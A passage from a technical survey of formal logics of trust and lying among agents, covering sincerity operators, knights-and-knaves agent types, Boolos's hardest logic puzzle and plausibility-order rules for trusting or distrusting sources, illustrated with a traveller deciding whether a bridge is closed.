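Cautious trust can hold vacuously, because an "if … then" sentence with a false first part counts as true. Demolombe's six kinds of trust have the same weakness. If h is certain that s will say nothing about the bridge, h counts as trusting both the sincerity and the validity of s on the claim that the bridge is closed, even if h considers s a habitual liar.

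The assumption that h notices every silence makes this problem worse. Whenever s has not told h φ, h believes that s has not, and so trusts s's sincerity on φ. Therefore h can lack this trust only if s has told h φ. Trust in competence has a similar problem. If h already believes φ, then h believes "if s believes φ, then φ is true" for any s, and so trusts even an unreliable source's competence on φ.

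Suppose two travellers are both certain that s will stay silent, but only one would believe s if s did speak. The definitions attribute the same trust in s's sincerity to both. That trust may have no effect until s speaks, but if s unexpectedly says that the bridge is closed, the travellers should react differently, and the trust attributed to them beforehand doesn't explain why. The definitions leave out a disposition to believe s, which is a large part of what people mean by trusting someone who has not yet spoken.

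Demolombe's later paper *Graded Trust*, written for AAMAS's *Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies* (2009), offers a solution. It argues that almost all definitions of trust share a pattern, the belief that a source shows some regularity. To trust s's sincerity on φ is to believe that in every circumstance where s tells h φ, s believes φ. If these circumstances include ones that h is sure are not actual, the two travellers can differ in their trust, because they disagree about what s would be doing if s spoke.

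This reading also allows degrees of trust, which can vary both with how strongly h believes in the regularity and with how regular h takes s to be. For example, a traveller may be quite sure that s lies half the time, or have only a hunch that s almost never lies.

Amgoud and Demolombe include a rule for combining regularities, which is easiest to follow with probabilities. Suppose that when s says the bridge is closed, s believes it 80% of the time. When s believes the report, it is true 90% of the time, and when s does not, it is true 30% of the time. The probability that the report is true is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Of this, 0.06 comes from cases like the flood, where s speaks the truth without believing it. The logic itself uses ranked levels such as low, medium and high instead of probabilities. It takes the lower of two levels where this calculation multiplies, and the higher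 where it adds.

The regularity reading still has trouble with reports that s would never make. In the longer paper, sincerity has the highest level when s believes φ in every situation where s says it, and the lowest when s believes φ in none of them. If s says φ in no situation, both conditions hold trivially, but another axiom allows only one level. So the definition makes sense only for reports that s might make, much as a conditional probability is usually undefined when its condition has probability zero.

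Other accounts avoid the problem by requiring h to expect a report, or to have received one. Under Lorini and Demolombe's definition, as the AAMAS paper summarises it, h trusts s to do something if h has a goal and believes that the action will achieve the goal, that s is able to perform the action, and that s intends to. If the action is telling h something, h must expect s to speak, so a source that h expects to stay silent no longer counts as trusted.

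The reference to goals also causes a difficulty. Discussing a similar definition by Herzig and colleagues, Leturc and Bonnet point out that when the action is telling h something, the result is that h believes it. To trust s to say that the bridge is closed, h would therefore need the goal of believing that it is closed. But the traveller wants to know whether the bridge is closed, and would probably prefer it to be open.

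The logic of Aldini and colleagues blocks vacuous trust, because h must believe that s made the report before the report can be a basis for trust. But it models h's readiness to accept a claim rather than the sincerity of whoever made it. Its support operator connects only sentences without belief operators, so "s believes that the bridge is closed" would have to be treated as an unanalysed sentence.

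Only the regularity reading, of these accounts, describes trust in a source that h does not expect to hear from. The others are better suited to a hearer who has received a report and must decide what to conclude from it.

### A logic of trust in sincerity alone

Leturc and Bonnet's 2018 logic is for a hearer in just that position. It has no operator for being told something, because it assumes that s has already made the report. T_hs φ means that h trusts the sincerity of s in saying φ. Belief obeys KD45, and trust has five axioms:

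- **K**: (T_hs φ ∧ T_hs (φ → ψ)) → T_hs ψ. Trust carries over to consequences.
- **D**: T_hs φ → ¬T_hs ¬φ. h does not trust the sincerity of s on both a claim and its negation.
- **4**: T_hs φ → B_h T_hs φ. If h trusts s, h believes that h does.
- **5**: ¬T_hs φ → B_h ¬T_hs φ. If h does not trust s, h believes that h does not.
- **S**: T_hs φ → B_h B_s φ. If h trusts the sincerity of s on φ, then h believes that s believes φ.

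Axiom S gives the operator its meaning, since h's trust leads only to a belief about what s thinks, not about the bridge.

The converse of S is not an axiom. If h has watched s walk up to the barrier and turn back, h may well believe s thinks the bridge is closed, without trusting anything s says. Leturc and Bonnet leave the converse out because h's beliefs about s may be wrong, and h should be free to withhold trust as protection.

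Axiom D is redundant. If h trusted s on both φ and ¬φ, then by S, h would believe that s believes both. But h also believes that s's beliefs are consistent, since that is a theorem of the logic, so h's beliefs would be contradictory.

Axiom K is easier to defend here than for Liau's trust in a source's judgement. If the financial adviser is ideally rational and believes that the company's finances are excellent, and that excellent finances make it worth investing in, then the adviser also believes that it is worth investing in. The commission does not change this, because the client relies only on the adviser believing the two premises. A less natural result of using a normal operator is that h trusts the sincerity of every source on every theorem of logic, even though few sources have ever asserted one.

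The semantics replaces Liau's lists with a relation between worlds. For each world, the model specifies a set of worlds for h's trust in s, and T_hs φ is true when φ is true in all of them. The set must include every world that, as far as h can tell, s might consider possible. So if φ is true throughout the set, h believes that s believes φ, which is axiom S. Leturc and Bonnet prove that the axioms yield exactly the formulas that are true in all such models.

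They also derive a principle for suspecting a lie:

B_h B_s φ → ¬T_hs ¬φ

If h believes that s thinks the bridge is open, perhaps because h saw s watching the carts cross this morning, then h cannot trust the sincerity of s in saying that it is closed. The converse does not hold, because h may lack trust in s simply from having no idea what s believes.

### Two honest sources who disagree

Suppose s has said the bridge is closed and t has said it is open. A model with two worlds, c (closed) and o (open), shows that h can trust the sincerity of both. In each world, h considers both c and o possible, s considers only c possible, and t considers only o possible. The set is {c} for h's trust in s and {o} for h's trust in t. All the conditions hold, so h trusts s on "closed" and t on "open".

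In this model, h believes that s thinks the bridge is closed and that t thinks it is open. One of them is mistaken in both worlds, so h believes that too, but h has no belief about which one. The table compares this with BIT.

| | Liau's trust in judgement | Trust in sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| What h believes after a trusted report of "closed" | The bridge is closed. | The source believes that the bridge is closed. |
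| Can h trust s on "closed" and t on "open"? | Not once h believes that both have made their reports. | Yes. |
| Can h trust one source on both "closed" and "open"? | Yes, because h may trust its answer whichever it is. | No. |

If h trusts only the sources' sincerity, h can keep believing that both are honest and attribute the conflict to someone's error. To form a belief about the bridge, h must also trust the competence of one source, and h cannot consistently trust the competence of both. So h has to work out which of them was in a better position to see.

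If t says "open" at breakfast and "closed" at noon, then under axiom D, h cannot trust t's sincerity on both statements. Leturc and Bonnet compare this to police officers who trust their witnesses as long as they do not get contradictory information. But both statements may have been sincere if t walked down to the river in between and changed their mind. The logic cannot represent time, so it treats this case the same as one in which t lied and then contradicted the lie.

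The last row of the table also shows why one cannot simply add axiom S to BIT. Bill trusts Mary's judgement on whether a stock will go up, whichever way she answers. Axiom S would require him to believe, before she answers, both that she thinks it will go up and that she thinks it will not. The axiom suits trust in a report that h has already received, but Bill is only ready to accept whichever report Mary makes.

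### Trust through others and between groups

Trust in sincerity is not transitive either. Suppose s tells h "I trust the sincerity of t on the bridge being open", and h trusts the sincerity of s in saying this. It does not follow that h trusts the sincerity of t, because s may be honest but a poor judge of character. Leturc and Bonnet prove a weaker result:

T_hs T_st φ → B_h B_s B_t φ

If h trusts that s is sincere, h can conclude that s believes that t believes the bridge is open. But h cannot conclude from this what t believes or whether the bridge is open.

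Leturc and Bonnet extend their logic to groups: one group trusts another on φ when every member of the first trusts the sincerity of every member of the second on φ. This shared trust also satisfies K and D, and it implies that each member of the trusting group believes that each member of the other group believes φ. They call this common belief, but it is weaker than what logicians usually mean by the term, which also requires everyone to believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. For example, the travellers may each trust the villagers without knowing that the other travellers do.

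Unanimity is a demanding condition because one honest dissenter is enough to prevent shared trust. If h trusts the sincerity of s on "closed" and of t on "open", no group of travellers that includes h can have shared trust in the pair on either claim.

### A weaker form of honesty

Pearce and Uridia also separate honesty from reliability. Their example is a buyer at a flea market who believes that the trader sincerely thinks an appliance works, but finds signs of damage and does not buy it. They keep Liau's neighbourhood semantics, and like Leturc and Bonnet they leave the report itself implicit. One of their two logics includes axiom S. The other has a different axiom:

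T_hs φ → B_h ¬B_s ¬φ

This means that if h trusts s on φ, then h believes that s does not believe ¬φ. It follows from axiom S if everyone's beliefs are consistent, but Pearce and Uridia use a logic of belief that does not require consistency, so neither axiom implies the other in their systems.

The difference between the axioms matters when a source has no opinion. Suppose s has no idea whether the bridge is closed, but says it is closed just to end the conversation. If lying means saying what one believes to be false, s has not lied. The weaker axiom allows h to trust s while believing that s has no opinion, but Axiom S does not.

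## Working out who is a liar from what is said

A hearer h who has just met a speaker s may not know whether s is honest, a liar or someone who speaks without an opinion. In the logics of trust in sincerity, h has to settle that separately. In Fenrong Liu and Yanjing Wang's 2013 logic of agent types, h can sometimes work it out from the conversation.

### Types as conditions on speaking

A type is a condition that a speaker must meet before announcing something. The three basic types are:

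- **Truth-teller** (TT): s can announce φ only if φ is true.
- **Liar** (LL): s can announce φ only if φ is false.
- **Bluffer** (LT): s can announce anything.

The language has basic sentences such as p and LL(s), which means that s is a liar, and operators for knowledge and announcements. K_h φ means that h knows φ. Knowledge works like belief, except that the actual world is always among those h considers possible, so h cannot know something false. [!_s φ]ψ means that if s can announce φ, ψ is true afterwards, and ⟨!_s φ⟩ψ means that s can announce φ and ψ is true afterwards. There is no operator for trust. The nearest equivalent is K_h TT(s), which means that h knows s is a truth teller and amounts to trusting the validity of s on every subject.

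Each world in a model specifies the speakers' types as well as the facts, so a speaker s can be a liar in one world and a truth-teller in another. When s announces φ, everyone hears it, and the announcement removes every world in which s could not have made it. The facts and types in the remaining worlds stay the same.

At the river, s says that the bridge is closed and t says that it is open. If h knows only that each of them is a truth-teller or a liar, h starts with eight possible worlds. The announcement by s leaves the worlds in which s is a truth-teller and the bridge is closed, or s is a liar and the bridge is open. After t's announcement, two worlds remain. In one, the bridge is open, s is a liar and t is a truth-teller. In the other, the bridge is closed, s is a truth-teller and t is a liar. So h knows that exactly one of them is a liar, but still doesn't know whether the bridge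 is open.

### Three travellers accuse each other

Puzzles of this kind are called "knights and knaves", after an island invented by the logician Raymond Smullyan, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A Russian study group's handout on Liu and Wang's logic, Формальная философия's *Динамическая эпистемическая логика для «Рыцарей» и «Лжецов»*, includes one that fits the river. A third traveller, u, joins s and t, and h knows that each of the three is a truth-teller or a liar. They make these announcements in order:

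1. s says that t is a liar.
2. t says that u is a liar.
3. u says that s and t are both liars.

| s | t | u | What happens to this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth-teller | truth-teller | truth-teller | Goes at step 1: s would be saying something false. |
| truth-teller | truth-teller | liar | Goes at step 1, for the same reason. |
| liar | liar | truth-teller | Goes at step 1: s would be a liar saying something true. |
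| liar | liar | liar | Goes at step 1, for the same reason. |
| truth-teller | liar | liar | Goes at step 2: t would be a liar saying something true. |
| liar | truth-teller | truth-teller | Goes at step 2: t would be a truth-teller saying something false. |
| truth-teller | liar | truth-teller | Goes at step 3: u would be a truth-teller saying something false. |
| liar | truth-teller | liar | Remains. |

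So s and u are liars and t is a truth-teller. As a formula, the solution is:

⟨!_s LL(t)⟩ ⟨!_t LL(u)⟩ ⟨!_u (LL(s) ∧ LL(t))⟩ K_h (LL(s) ∧ TT(t) ∧ LL(u))

From this and the earlier reports about the bridge, h can infer that the bridge is open, even though none of the three accusations mentioned it and two came from liars.

Mistakes are easy to make without a list of worlds. Liu's *Diversity of Agents and their Interaction* (2007), which uses an early version of the logic, discusses a visitor who asks an islander called Aurora what type she is but doesn't hear her answer. Another islander, Boniface, then says that Aurora called herself a liar. No truth-teller or liar can call themselves a liar, since it would be false from a truth-teller and true from a liar, so Boniface is a liar. The visitor cannot tell which type Aurora is, because either type would claim to be a truth-teller. But Liu concludes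 that she is a truth-teller because she must have said she was one.

### A question that works on liars

If h can ask only s and does not know whether s is a truth-teller or a liar, a direct question about the bridge is no use. h can get the truth from either type by asking a longer question.

| The bridge | s | "Is the bridge open?" | "If I asked you whether the bridge is open, would you say yes?" |
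|---|---|---|---|
| open | truth-teller | yes | yes |
| open | liar | no | yes |
| closed | truth-teller | no | no |
| closed | liar | yes | no |

In the last row, the liar would answer "yes" to the direct question. The true answer to the longer question is therefore "yes", so the liar says "no". This "no" is the correct answer to the direct question because the lying applies twice and cancels out.

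Liu and Wang's extended language has an operator [?_s φ] for asking s whether φ, after which s can answer only φ or ¬φ. In this notation, the longer question to s is whether [?_s p]⟨!_s p⟩⊤ is true, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. The formula means that if h asked s whether the bridge is open, s could answer that it is.

The question can't settle whether the bridge is open if s might be a bluffer. With three possible types there are six worlds, and the answer "yes" removes the two in which the bridge is closed and s is a truth-teller or a liar. The world in which the bridge is closed and s is a bluffer remains, because a bluffer can answer "yes" to anything. A more elaborate question doesn't help, since no answer removes a world in which the speaker is a bluffer.

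A source may instead toss a coin to decide whether to lie. Rabern and Rabern (2008), in *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, point out that the question still works if h asks what such a source would say "in your current mental state", because the coin has already made it a truth-teller or a liar for the moment. The question fails only if the coin directly determines the answer, whatever h asks.

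### The hardest logic puzzle ever

In 1996 the philosopher George Boolos gave the name "the hardest logic puzzle ever" to a puzzle about three gods. In this report's terms, the gods s, t and u are a truth-teller, a liar and a bluffer in some order, and they all know who is who. They understand h's language but answer "da" or "ja", one of which means "yes" and the other "no", and h does not know which. The task is for h to identify all three gods with three yes-or-no questions, each put to a single god.

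Rabern and Rabern solve the "Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" with questions of the form "If I asked you q, would you say ja?" Truth-tellers and liars both answer "ja" exactly when the true answer to q is "yes", whether "ja" means "yes" or "no". This works because the lying and the meaning of "ja" each affect the answer twice, so their effects cancel out.

1. h asks t, in this form, whether s is the bluffer. If t says "ja", then either t is telling h that s is the bluffer or t is the bluffer, so u is not. If t says "da", then s is not the bluffer, for similar reasons.
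2. h now has a god who is not the bluffer, and asks that god, in the same form, whether it is the truth-teller.
3. h asks the same god whether t is the bluffer, which settles the other two.

Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four of the six possible arrangements of the gods, so two questions are not enough if every question gets a yes-or-no answer. But h can also ask a question that a god cannot answer. If h asks the truth-teller whether its reply to this very question will be its word for "no", neither reply would be truthful. Rabern and Rabern treat failing to answer as a third possible response, and use it to solve Boolos's original puzzle in two questions. Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in Its Purest Form*, object that Boolos's rules oblige the gods to answer. They prove that no method is certain to work in fewer than three questions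 if h may ask only questions that the gods can answer. Wheeler and Barahona (2012), in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, prove that three questions are also necessary if h may ask unanswerable questions but the bluffer may choose to stay silent.

Liu and Wang verify a standard solution in their logic and then change what the gods know. In step 1, h asks t about the type of s, so the solution relies on t knowing that type. Liu and Wang prove that if each god knows only its own type, the puzzle has no solution, however many questions h may ask.

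One line of questioning shows the difficulty. For simplicity, the gods answer in h's language. h asks s "Are you the bluffer?" and s says "yes". A truth-teller would have said "no", so s is the liar or the bluffer. h asks t the same question and gets the same answer. So u is the truth-teller, but u does not know which of the other two is the bluffer. Both s and t now know, but neither can help h, because the bluffer may happen to give the same answers the liar would give in its place.

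In *How to Solve "The Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever" and Its Generalization*, Vallstrom (2022) proves that h can identify any number of gods, given enough questions, if and only if the bluffers are fewer than the others. So if one of s and t at the river is a truth-teller and the other is a bluffer, h has no method that is certain to tell them apart. Each may call the other the bluffer, and the real bluffer may keep answering as a truth-teller would if their roles were reversed.

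That result is about certainty. If the bluffer tosses a fair coin for every answer and h asks the same question ten times, the chance of ten identical answers is 1 in 512, so h will almost certainly expose the bluffer. But a bluffer doesn't have to toss a coin, because the type permits any announcement. A bluffer can also be a careful deceiver who answers consistently, and repeating the question won't expose a deceiver of that kind.

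### Liars who are wrong

So far a liar has been someone who says only false things, whatever they believe. Under this definition, a liar who has never been near the river still cannot say that the bridge is closed when it is, so h could use the liar to find out anything, even things the liar has no way of knowing, such as tomorrow's weather.

Liu and Wang therefore also define types by what the speaker knows. A subjective truth-teller announces φ only if it knows φ, and a subjective liar announces φ only if it knows that φ is false. Neither can say anything about a bridge it knows nothing about. Since whatever is known is true, everything a subjective liar says is still false.

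A liar can say something true by accident only if lying is defined by what the speaker believes. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) calls an announcement of φ truthful if the speaker believes φ, lying if the speaker believes ¬φ, and bluffing if the speaker is uncertain. In the case of the flood, s's lie that the bridge is closed is true. If h knows that s always lies, h would conclude that the bridge is open and set off for a bridge that is no longer there.

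So if types depend on belief, knowing that s is a liar lets h infer only what s believes. When s says "closed", h can infer that s believes the bridge is open. To conclude that it *is* open, h must also assume that s is competent, just as with an honest source.

### What it costs not to know the type

If h knows that s is a liar and that s is right about the bridge, h can learn as much from asking s a yes-or-no question about it as from asking an honest expert, because h can reverse the answer. In Liu's basic case, a hearer who is told "not p" by a speaker they know to be a liar learns p. Reversing reports is a form of distrust, which some logics turn into a rule for revising beliefs.

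The equivalence holds only for yes-or-no questions. If exactly one of five bridges is open and h asks which, a truth-teller's answer identifies it, while a liar's answer rules out only one bridge. Three yes-or-no questions to the liar are enough for h to find the open bridge. Similarly, if a liar volunteers that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running, h learns only that at least one of these claims is false.

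The main obstacle to h learning from s is not knowing how often s lies. Suppose h thinks the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and s says that it is closed. If s lies 10% of the time whichever is the case, the probability that the bridge is open falls to 10%. If s lies 90% of the time, it rises to 90%, so the statement is just as informative. If s lies half the time, it stays at 50% and h learns nothing about the bridge.

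The probability also stays at 50% if s either always lies or never does and h considers both equally likely. But h can then find out which by asking s a question to which h already knows the answer, and so learn whether the earlier report about the bridge was a lie. If s decides afresh each time whether to lie, h learns nothing about the earlier report from such a test.

### Liars with a purpose

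Real liars rarely lie about everything. If s wants travellers to take the ferry, s gains nothing by lying about the weather and could be caught, since h can see the sky. Suppose that h's model includes only sources that always tell the truth and sources that always lie. h asks whether it is raining, s answers correctly, and h rules out every world in which s always lies. When s then says that the bridge is closed, h counts as knowing that it is closed, although it is open, so the test question has made h easier to deceive. Unless the model includes s's actual type, the logic does not guarantee that what h counts as knowing is true.

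One repair is to add weaker types. Формальная философия lists a "cautious liar", who announces φ only when it knows that φ is false and that not everyone in the group knows this. If h asks about the rain, the cautious liar can give neither answer, and its silence reveals its type. A more realistic liar would tell the truth in that case. Liu and Wang's language can also express this type, with the condition that s either knows φ, or knows both that φ is false and that not everyone knows this. This liar answers truthfully whenever the answer is common knowledge. If s knows whether the bridge is open and knows that h does not, s can give either answer.

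Including this type in the model keeps h from drawing the false conclusion, but h no longer learns anything about the bridge from s. The weaker the condition for speaking, the fewer worlds an announcement removes, and a bluffer's announcement removes none. h might still catch a liar who misjudges what h knows. If h saw carts on the bridge this morning and s takes h for a new arrival, h can test s by asking about the bridge. Representing this requires types based on belief, since s is wrong about how much h knows.

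A speaker's type can also depend on what the sentence is about. In *Who Is Guilty?* (*Recreational Mathematics Magazine*, 2021), otherwise truthful islanders may lie when asked "Are you guilty?" Liu and Wang's conditions can refer to the announced sentence and what people know, but not to what the sentence is about. One could extend them by giving each sentence its own condition. A suitable type for the ferry owner's brother would let him say "the bridge is closed" at any time but "the bridge is open" only when it is true, so h could rely on "open" but would learn nothing from "closed".

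The model can include many such types at once, each in different worlds, but h still has to think of the right one in advance. Liu acknowledges that h's view of a source may change gradually and that this calls for probabilities, which h could estimate from the source's record. Liu also mentions attaching the type to each announcement instead of to the speaker. That suits a source that lies only when it benefits from lying, but then h learns nothing about what s says next from catching s in one lie, unless h also assumes some connection between the announcements.

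Neither change helps once h has ruled out the truth. If h has concluded that s is a truth-teller and that the bridge is closed, and then sees a cart cross it, no world in the model fits what h has seen. Announcements in this logic can only remove worlds, so h cannot bring back those in which s was lying.

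## Trust and distrust as rules for changing beliefs

h can recover from a lie more easily if a report does not delete the worlds that conflict with it, but only ranks them as less plausible.

### Ranking the worlds

A plausibility order is a set of worlds ranked from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. h believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. If φ is true in every world of the order, h *irrevocably knows* φ, and nothing h learns later can undo that knowledge.

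Four worlds are enough for the river:

| World | The bridge | The ferry |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | open | running |
| c1 | closed | running |
| o2 | open | idle |
| c2 | closed | idle |

Suppose that h starts with the order o1 > c1 > (o2, c2), where ">" means "is more plausible than" and the brackets mark a tie. Then h believes that the bridge is open and the ferry is running. If h is wrong, h's next guess is that the bridge is closed and the ferry is running. The two worlds with an idle ferry come last. If the ferry is idle, h has no opinion about the bridge, since a flood might have closed the bridge and stopped the ferry, or the ferryman might have gone home because everyone was using the bridge.

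The order therefore determines both what h believes now and what h would believe after learning some further fact for certain. To find the latter, one deletes the worlds that the fact rules out and looks at the best of those that remain. For example, if h walked to the landing and found the ferry idle, only o2 and c2 would remain, and h would stop believing that the bridge is open.

### Trust as a rule

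Rodenhäuser (2014), in *A Matter of Trust*, treats trust as a disposition to change one's beliefs in a particular way when a source speaks. He developed this idea with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets. Formally, h's attitude to s is a function that maps any plausibility order and any proposition φ to the order h adopts on hearing φ from s. The new order may contain fewer worlds than the old one, but no new ones.

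In Liau's logic BIT, trust is a list of propositions and everything happens at one moment, whereas here a report is an event with a before and an after. The rule also covers reports that s never makes, so unlike Demolombe's original definitions, it can distinguish two travellers who both expect s to stay silent when only one of them would believe s if s spoke.

Rodenhäuser identifies seven main degrees of trust and "semi-trust". The table shows how each affects h's order when s says that the bridge is closed.

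| h's attitude to s | What h does on hearing "closed" | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible trust | Deletes every open world. | c1 > c2 |
| Strong trust | Ranks every closed world above every open one. | c1 > c2 > o1 > o2 |
| Moderate trust | Breaks ties in favour of closed worlds, then moves the best closed worlds to the top. | c1 > o1 > c2 > o2 |
| Minimal trust | Moves the best closed worlds to the top. | c1 > o1 > (o2, c2) |
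| Semi-trust | Moves the best closed worlds level with the best worlds overall. | (o1, c1) > (o2, c2) |
| Weak semi-trust | Makes the best closed worlds at least as plausible as the worst open ones. | no change |
| Bare semi-trust | Checks that there is at least one closed world. | no change |

With any of the four kinds of full trust, h comes to believe that the bridge is closed. They differ in what it takes to dislodge that belief:

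- If h finds the ferry idle, minimal trust leaves h with no opinion about the bridge, because o2 and c2 are still tied. Under moderate or strong trust, c2 ranks above o2, so h goes on believing that the bridge is closed.
- If h learns that whatever closes the bridge also stops the ferry, that rules out c1. Under moderate trust the best remaining world is o1, and h goes back to believing that the bridge is open. Under strong trust it is c2, so h still believes the report and concludes that the ferry is idle.
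- If h sees a cart cross the bridge, that rules out both closed worlds. Under strong trust h returns to o1 without difficulty. Under infallible trust no worlds are left.

Infallible trust is therefore as unforgiving as the announcements of known truth-tellers, and it is a poor choice for any source that might lie.

Semi-trust is for sources that deserve some attention but not belief. In Rodenhäuser's example, someone who expects a fine day hears a forecast of heavy rain. They may not come to believe that it will rain, but they may stop believing that it will be fine and take an umbrella. At the river, semi-trust ranks o1 and c1 equally, so h becomes undecided about the bridge. That is a sensible response to a helpful stranger who may not know the area.

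The last two kinds do not change this order. If h had ranked both open worlds above both closed ones, weak semi-trust would bring the best closed world level with the worst open one. Bare semi-trust never changes the ranking. It suits a source that has nothing new to tell h but never contradicts what h knows. This is very little trust, and Rodenhäuser says he is pushing the notion of acceptance to its limit.

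### The state that a rule leaves unchanged

If h already believes that the bridge is closed, a report that it is closed changes nothing under minimal trust, because the best closed worlds are already at the top. Rodenhäuser calls a state the *fixed point* of a rule if the rule always produces that state and changes nothing once h is in it. Belief is therefore the fixed point of minimal trust. Infallible trust also produces belief, but belief is not its fixed point, because someone who merely believes that the bridge is closed still has open worlds for the rule to delete.

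| Attitude to the source | State that a report of φ leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Infallible trust | h irrevocably knows φ. |
| Strong trust | h strongly believes φ: every φ-world ranks above every other world. |
| Moderate trust | h believes φ, and no φ-world ties with a world where φ is false. |
| Minimal trust | h believes φ. |
| Semi-trust | h does not believe ¬φ. |
| Weak semi-trust | h does not rank every ¬φ-world above every φ-world. |
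| Bare semi-trust | h does not irrevocably know ¬φ. |

These states run from the most demanding to the least, and the rules have the same order of strength. After a report from a strongly trusted source, the same report from a minimally trusted one adds nothing, but a strongly trusted source can still add something after a minimally trusted one. Rodenhäuser illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which a person can read in a tabloid that there are tigers in the Amazon, read it in an article in *Nature*, or go there and see them. A tabloid reader would still learn something from seeing the tigers, but someone who had already seen them would learn nothing from the tabloid.

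The match between rules and states has one complication, which arises when s says something that h irrevocably knows to be false. One might want a rule of trust to guarantee both that h always believes what s says and that h always has at least one world left. No rule can do this:

1. Suppose that the bridge is open in every world of h's order, and s says that it is closed.
2. If h must believe s, then the bridge is closed in all the most plausible worlds of the new order.
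3. The rule cannot add worlds, so the new order contains no world in which the bridge is closed.
4. So the new order has no most plausible worlds, which means that it has no worlds at all.

The ordinary versions of strong, moderate and minimal trust ignore such a report, so h's order stays the same even though h does not believe what s said. The state in the table is therefore not quite the fixed point. The two match exactly only for "strict" versions of these rules and of semi-trust and weak semi-trust, which leave h with no worlds after such a report. The classical theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, also requires h to accept the new information, even if this makes h's beliefs inconsistent. Rodenhäuser sees no compelling reason to prefer either solution. But if the source may be lying, ignoring the report is clearly better, since otherwise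 one obvious lie would destroy all of h's beliefs.

### Distrust and indifference

Each of these rules has an opposite. If h distrusts s, hearing φ from s changes h's order exactly as hearing ¬φ from a trusted source would, so the table of rules also describes distrust. For example, if h minimally distrusts s and s says that the bridge is open, h moves to c1 > o1 > (o2, c2) and believes that it is closed. Rodenhäuser models this on the liar in Smullyan's puzzles, from whom a visitor can learn the truth by believing the opposite of what he says.

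Distrust in this sense differs from indifference, which leaves h's order unchanged whatever s says. In Rodenhäuser's example, Bart tells Jessica that he really is the man of her dreams. She dismisses this and keeps the opinion she already had, rather than concluding from his claim that he isn't. Under semi-distrust, h stops believing a claim because s has made it, but does not come to believe the opposite. If h believes that the bridge is open and a semi-distrusted s says so too, h becomes undecided. BIT can describe Jessica, the doubter and the visitor to Smullyan's island only as lacking trust.

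The rules do not represent h's reasons. Whether h thinks that s lies about everything or that s is honest but always misreads the signs, h may follow the same rule of distrust. The reason matters once s finds out how h reacts. If s is honest but muddled, it will go on being wrong, and h can go on reversing what it says. But a liar who knows that h reverses everything can say "open" to make h believe "closed", so distrust works as a rule only as long as the source does not adapt to it.

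h need not apply the same rule to everything s says. Rodenhäuser also defines *mixtures*, in which the choice of rule depends on the report or on h's present beliefs. For instance, h can strongly trust s on "the bridge is open" and ignore s on "the bridge is closed". This is a good policy if s's brother runs the ferry. One of Rodenhäuser's own examples is a person who trusts their own eyes unless they believe that they are drunk.

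### When trusted sources disagree

Suppose that h strongly trusts s, only minimally trusts t, and starts with the original order. When s says that the bridge is closed, h's order becomes c1 > c2 > o1 > o2. When t then says that it is open, the best open world moves to the top, which gives o1 > c1 > c2 > o2. So h now believes t, despite trusting s more.

With every kind of full trust, h believes the latest report as long as it fits some world h still considers possible. Only infallible trust in s would have kept h from believing t, because it would have left no open worlds. h's greater trust in s still affects the order, but lower down. There c2 ranks above o2, so if h now finds the ferry idle, h goes back to believing s. If h had trusted both sources minimally, the two reports would have returned h to the original order, and an idle ferry would have left h undecided.

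In one of Rodenhäuser's mixtures, h ignores a report if h already believes the opposite and otherwise accepts it. This prevents the latest speaker from always determining what h believes, but it gives that power to the first speaker instead. If h begins with no opinion about the bridge and s says "closed", h believes it, and t can no longer change h's mind.

Full trust can make it impossible to suspend judgement when two equally trusted sources contradict each other, although many people would respond that way. Suppose there are only two worlds, one closed and one open, and the closed one is ranked higher. A fully trusted report of "closed" either leaves the order unchanged or deletes the open world, and a fully trusted report of "open" either puts the open world on top or deletes the closed one. No sequence of such reports can produce a tie. Rodenhäuser uses this case to prove that no collection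 of fully trusted sources, however large, can lead h from every order to every other order that keeps the same worlds or fewer, whereas a collection that includes infallible trust, minimal trust and semi-trust can. If h only semi-trusts t, then t's "open" after s's "closed" ranks the two worlds equally, and h suspends judgement. It is therefore useful for h to have some sources that h does not fully trust.

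### Putting numbers on trust

In Rodenhäuser's system, when two sources contradict each other and h trusts both fully but neither infallibly, how much h trusts the later source doesn't affect which one h believes. Lorini and colleagues' extension of BIT lets h weigh one report against another. It gives each world a degree of exceptionality for h, which in their examples runs from 0 to 5. The most plausible worlds have degree 0, and at least one world must have that degree. h believes φ with a strength equal to the lowest degree among the worlds where φ is false. For example, if world c, where the bridge is closed, has degree 0 and world o, where it is open, has degree 3, h believes with strength 3 that the bridge is closed. If both have degree 0, h is undecided.

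As in BIT, the model lists the propositions on which h trusts s, but each now has a degree of trust from 1 to 5. h can still trust s on both answers to a question, but not on anything that h knows to be false. h always knows how much h trusts s.

What happens when s speaks depends on h's policy. Under both of the policies that Lorini and colleagues define, h ignores a report of φ if h does not trust s on φ. If h trusts s on φ to degree α, the *additive policy* has two steps:

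- Subtract the same amount from every φ-world, so that the best of them has degree 0.
- Add α to every world where φ is false, up to the maximum of 5.

The *compensatory policy* takes h's earlier beliefs more seriously:

- Subtract α from every φ-world, but stop at 0.
- Add α to every world where φ is false, up to the maximum, unless h already believed that φ was false. In that case leave those worlds alone.

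The exception ensures that some world always has degree 0. Without it, a report that contradicted h's beliefs could raise the degree of every world h thought most plausible without lowering any other world's degree to 0.

### The order of the reports

Suppose h starts undecided about whether the bridge is open, and trusts s to degree 3 and t to degree 1, whichever answer each gives. Under the additive policy, when s says "closed", c stays at 0 and o rises to 3. When t then says "open", o drops to 0 because it is the best open world, and c rises to 1 because h trusts t to degree 1. So h believes that the bridge is open, with strength 1.

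Under the compensatory policy, s's report again sets c to 0 and o to 3, but t's report lowers o by only one degree, to 2. Since h already believed that the bridge was closed, c stays at 0. So h still believes that it is closed, but with strength 2 instead of 3.

The table also gives the results when t speaks first.

| Policy | Reports | After the first report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
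| Additive | s "closed", then t "open" | closed, strength 3 | open, strength 1 |
| Additive | t "open", then s "closed" | open, strength 1 | closed, strength 3 |
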